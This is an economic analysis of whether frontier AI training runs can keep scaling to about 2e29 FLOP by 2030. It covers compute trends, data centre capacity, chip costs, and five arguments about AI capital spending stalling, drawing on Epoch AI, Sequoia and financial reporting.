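Epoch's current estimates suggest that individual training runs have kept growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, slightly faster than the fourfold growth in the 2024 report. It estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the 2024 report. Taken at face value, these estimates are the best evidence that developers are willing to pay for ever-larger runs.

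Developers of closed models have mostly stopped publishing the information needed to check the trend. Epoch AI acknowledges that its data on them is limited after early 2025, so the trend provides little information about the period when spending rose most. It is uncertain even which training run was the largest. Transformer reported in 2025 that some people thought xAI had completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 1e26.

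GPT-5 broke the pattern of earlier GPT models. According to Transformer, which relied on Epoch's analysis, OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that this would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI could get similar improvements much more cheaply by training an existing model to reason. He did not expect another pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

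This weakens the first sign considerably, because GPT-5's revenue followed a smaller pretraining run than its predecessor's. An investor could reasonably conclude that sales depend on better methods and more capacity to serve customers. But Epoch's researchers expected the returns from the cheaper methods to run out and pretraining to grow again with GPT-6.

The data centers, at least, are large enough. The largest known one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Here is a calculation for a three-month run there, with the 2024 report's own assumptions:

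1.5 million × 2e15 FLOP per second × 40% × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 9.5e27 FLOP

For comparison, the largest training runs in mid-2024 used about 5e25 FLOP. Fourfold growth a year would bring them to about 1.2e27 by late 2026, and fivefold growth to 2e27. One existing site could therefore train a model with roughly five to eight times as much compute as the trend requires. But its owner has other uses for it, and SpaceX has agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

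A 2e29 FLOP training run needs 30 million H100-equivalents, twenty times the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would reach 30 million around the middle of 2029. The next large project is behind that schedule. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which implies that the record will double about every eleven months from now and reach 30 million in late 2030. Developers could reach 30 million sooner by linking several sites.

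The chips might also cost less than the 2024 report implied. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. If that continued from 2024 to 2030, the chips for the run would cost about $80 billion in today's money instead of $180 billion. But six more years at that rate is far from certain, because there was almost no improvement before mid-2024, and then computing power per dollar roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. A data center drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to build. A developer would have to start construction by the middle of 2028 to finish a three-month run in 2030, and probably earlier for a site of this size.

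## What could make the spending stall?

A developer that has to start building by the middle of 2028 needs willing investors for at least another year and a half. Spending could collapse. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Federal Reserve has compared the AI buildout with the broadband boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which ended in a crash. Spending could also keep rising, but more slowly. A collapse would probably rule out a 2e29 FLOP training run by 2030, while slower growth might not. There are five arguments that spending could stall, some for a collapse and others for slower growth.

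### The revenue gap

In June 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital asked how much customers would have to pay for AI to justify the money going into chips. Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question* takes Nvidia's annualized revenue, which must have been about $150 billion, and doubles it twice. The first doubling adds the rest of the data center, because Cahn put chips at half the total cost. The second leaves a 50% gross margin for the company that uses them:

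$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

Against this, Cahn assumed that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion a year in new AI revenue, and that six other companies would each earn $5 billion. Even with a few more companies included, revenue fell about $500 billion short. OpenAI, by far the largest seller, had revenue of $3.4 billion.

Cahn has since explained that the $600 billion is the revenue that one year's hardware purchases must bring in over their lifetime. It becomes a yearly requirement only if companies keep buying at that rate for as long as the hardware lasts.

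In *AI's $1.5T Question* (July 2026), Cahn raised the figure to $1.5 trillion. One way to reach it is to double the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026. Spread over six years, the useful life Alphabet gives for its servers, that is $250 billion a year. All purchases since ChatGPT's launch require about $3 trillion, or $500 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate. Other companies also sell AI, but their sales leave much of the gap unfilled.

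The usual reply is that investment comes before revenue, as railroads came before the towns along them. Cahn agreed, with reservations. A data center owner has less power to set prices than the owner of the only track between two cities, because anyone with enough money can build another data center. Chips also lose value when better ones arrive. Many railroad investors lost their money even though the railroads were useful.

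The evidence since 2024 mostly favors the reply. In 2024, the required revenue was more than 130 times what OpenAI and Anthropic earned in a year. By the third quarter of 2026, it was 14 times. Older chips have also held their value better than Cahn expected. FactSet (2026) found that rental rates and second-hand prices were holding up for chips launched three to six years earlier, partly because computing power was scarce. Epoch AI noted in May that hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% that year.

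Capex has risen for three years despite the gap, but it could stall if revenue stops growing. The two developers' combined revenue would pass $1.5 trillion in early 2029 if it tripled every year. If it stayed at $108 billion instead, the owners of today's chips would lose a great deal of money, and new orders would probably collapse.

### Capex overtakes cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the cash capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since the release of GPT-4, while their operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year. If those trends continued, the five companies' combined capex would exceed their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

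The four largest companies had a combined free cash flow of about −$25 billion that quarter, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) lists −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet, −$2.1 billion for Meta and +$18.6 billion for Microsoft. Moltzen calculates in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (2026) that Oracle fell short by another $5.4 billion in its latest quarter.

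Epoch's trends had Alphabet's capex passing its operating cash flow in early 2027, and Meta's doing so later that year. Both got there early, because the four companies' cash capex rose 108% in a year and their operating cash flow only 10%. Some of this was temporary, since Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up stocks of its own chips for sale. But Microsoft's surplus looks larger than it should, because some of the capacity it had ordered arrived late. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months, but that was down 70% from a year earlier.

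If Epoch's trends in capex and operating cash flow continued, cash flow would cover 72% of capex one year after capex overtook it, 52% after two years and 38% after three. The rest would have to come from savings, lenders or new shareholders.

Hyperscalers have already turned to all three. FactSet found that their new debt rose from 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. In June, Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion share sale, although $40 billion was mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, counts about $99 billion of bonds from Amazon in 2026 and $80 billion from Alphabet. Microsoft waited longest to borrow, but Moltzen lists it among four companies that borrowed $50 billion and €15 billion in eight days that fall.

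Borrowing is getting more expensive. Oracle now pays 8.65% on bonds due in 2046, Meta 7.35% and Microsoft 6.15%. In July, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk. Shareholders are less patient too. Alphabet's stock fell more than 12% after its October results, its worst day since the company went public.

The best reply is that all five companies are still profitable. A company that buys $60 billion of servers pays for them at once, but if the servers last six years, it subtracts only $10 billion a year from its profits. The companies' debt can also look modest beside their earnings. Brill reports that hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) have risen by $323 billion. Every company except Oracle has total debt of about one year's EBITDA or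 less.

Brill, a bond investor whose firm may hold some of this debt, expects the companies' free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. That looks affordable, given that American companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026. But EBITDA, a measure of earnings, leaves out depreciation, the cost of chips wearing out or becoming obsolete. FactSet warns that depreciation would be much higher if chips last three or four years instead of the five or six that companies assume.

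Brill's reassuring forecast also depends on capex growing more slowly. If capex kept growing 70% a year, free cash flow would not recover by 2029 unless the companies earned far more. If investors refused to lend any more, most hyperscalers could still spend the cash their businesses generate. Oracle, whose capex was 174% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, would have to cut back sharply. For the others, a shortage of cash is a much better reason to expect a slowdown in spending than a collapse.

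### Ordering for a year that hasn't come

Developers that rent their chips have a different problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it in Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if Amodei expected AI as capable as "a country of geniuses" within a few years.

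Amodei answered that data centers take a year or two to build or reserve. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing a year to start then. The contracts would run for about five years, so the total commitment would be $5 trillion. The table shows what happens if the forecast is wrong.

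| Growth in revenue | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

In this scenario, a company whose revenue grows fivefold still goes bankrupt. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would not save it. He was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would adopt it. Large companies need legal and security reviews before they can use a new product, and a new drug needs trials however well it is designed.

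A developer that buys too little computing also risks falling behind its rivals. Amodei gave a simplified example in which a developer pays $100 billion a year for computing, uses half to serve customers and earns $3 for every dollar of that half. Its revenue is $150 billion and its profit is $50 billion. If customers want only $75 billion worth, the developer loses $25 billion but has plenty of chips for research. If they want $225 billion worth, it makes a profit of $125 billion, but only a quarter of its chips are left for developing the next model, and a rival that ordered more could overtake it. Patel added that a developer with a good enough AI could use it for AI research or start its own companies without waiting for outside customers.

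Anthropic has so far had the second problem. Its annualized revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter, and another quarter of 47% growth would bring it to $100 billion, in line with the tenfold path. The company had to find computing power quickly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's deal for part of Colossus 2 also covers all of Colossus 1 and costs up to $15 billion a year, more than the company spent on computing in all of 2025. OpenAI is more at risk from the first problem because its revenue has stalled and its commitments are enormous.

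Of the five arguments, this one best supports a collapse. A developer can't simply slow down if it has already signed the contracts, and its failure would hurt the companies that built data centers for it. FactSet notes that hyperscalers depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. According to EconoTimes, the Bank of England has warned that large firms can be investors, customers and suppliers at the same time, which makes it hard to see who would bear the losses. But one developer's failure wouldn't necessarily stop the others, because the data centers would still exist and, in a shortage, other developers would want them.

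### Do longer lead times slow investors down?

Developers could avoid Amodei's problem by building in steps. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that investors would want to see what a tenfold increase in computing power earned before paying for another, and that each step would take longer than the last.

Epoch estimated the lead time for different amounts of investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
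|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Get a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Very roughly, the lead time grows by a year for every tenfold increase in investment. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and growth of 2.2-fold a year would bring that to $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch's best guess was that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. In Epoch's calculation the delays accumulate as the company grows, whereas adding just one year for each tenfold increase would move the date only to 2032.

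Epoch was fairly sure that each tenfold step would bring an increase, but not how large it would be. It wrote that the increase might be four months "instead of 8 months", which doesn't match the one-year figure it used elsewhere. It acknowledged that investors might be able to use better benchmarks to judge a model's worth before anyone deployed it, and that construction can go much faster than usual. For example, xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

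The first evidence goes against Epoch's prediction that spending growth would slow from its 2.2-fold trend. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026. But much of its 2026 spending probably reflects decisions from 2024 and 2025, when projects were smaller and quicker to build.

There are some signs of a slowdown after that. OpenAI forecast that its data centers would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold before. Cahn's *AI in 2026* predicted that many data centers would fall behind schedule that year, and late deliveries did lead Microsoft to cut its planned 2026 capex by $5 billion. Lenders have also started to act more like Epoch's cautious investors. Brill says they increasingly want faster repayment, and completed projects instead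 of ones under construction.

A training run of 2e29 FLOP needs much less than $1 trillion. On the original 2.2-fold trend, OpenAI's computing power would be worth $200 billion in late 2028. A delay of a year or so would move that to around the end of 2029, barely in time for a run in 2030. Epoch also pointed out that developers could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. Lead times are therefore a good reason to expect slower growth, but not a fall in spending.

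### Running out of other people's chips

So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimated that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

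That can't go on forever. If the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Once they run out of room, their growth can't exceed the world's. To keep growing fourfold, they would need everyone's purchases of computing power to grow fourfold too. Chips have lately been getting 1.49 times better per dollar each year, so capex would have to grow by

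4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7 times a year

The table starts from $1 trillion of capex in 2027, roughly what Fitzgerald expects from the four largest hyperscalers. It compares this growth with the earlier 70% trend, 23% growth in line with operating cash flow, and no growth.

| Yearly growth in capex | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Computing power bought in 2030, compared with 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | $2.7 trillion | $7.2 trillion | $19 trillion | 64 times |
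| 70% | $1.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $4.9 trillion | 16 times |
| 23% | $1.2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.9 trillion | 6 times |
| None | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 3.3 times |

The $19 trillion in the first row is close to the fifth of world output that GATE's planner would invest. If chips improved by 30% a year, the more cautious rate Epoch used in its May essay, the figure would be $29 trillion. Epoch concluded that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. Amodei, who is more optimistic than most people about AI, told Patel that he expected the economy to grow perhaps 10% to 20% a year, far too slowly for computing power to keep tripling.

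The limit probably won't apply as early as 2027. In Epoch's example, the two companies would have less than half of the world's computing power at the end of 2028. The limit would apply sooner if Google, Meta and SpaceX wanted more chips for their own models, or if owners of the remaining chips wouldn't give them up. Much of that capacity is already committed under long-term contracts.

This is an argument for slower growth, and a 2e29 run could still happen if growth slowed considerably. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its computing power would need to grow only about twofold a year to reach the required 30 million by the end of 2029. But the run would then occupy all of OpenAI's chips for three months. If OpenAI were willing to use only a quarter of its chips, it would need 120 million, which would require 2.9-fold growth a year.

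Whether the world would have enough chips for that depends on how far spending slows. About 13 million H100-equivalents were added worldwide in 2025, when the four largest hyperscalers spent $410 billion. If those four spent $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2029 and other buyers' spending rose in proportion, the world would add about 340 million H100-equivalents with chips still improving by 49% a year, or 220 million with chips improving by 30%. The run itself would need only 9% to 14% of them. A developer that wanted 120 million would need between a third and just over half, and would have to outbid everyone else for them.
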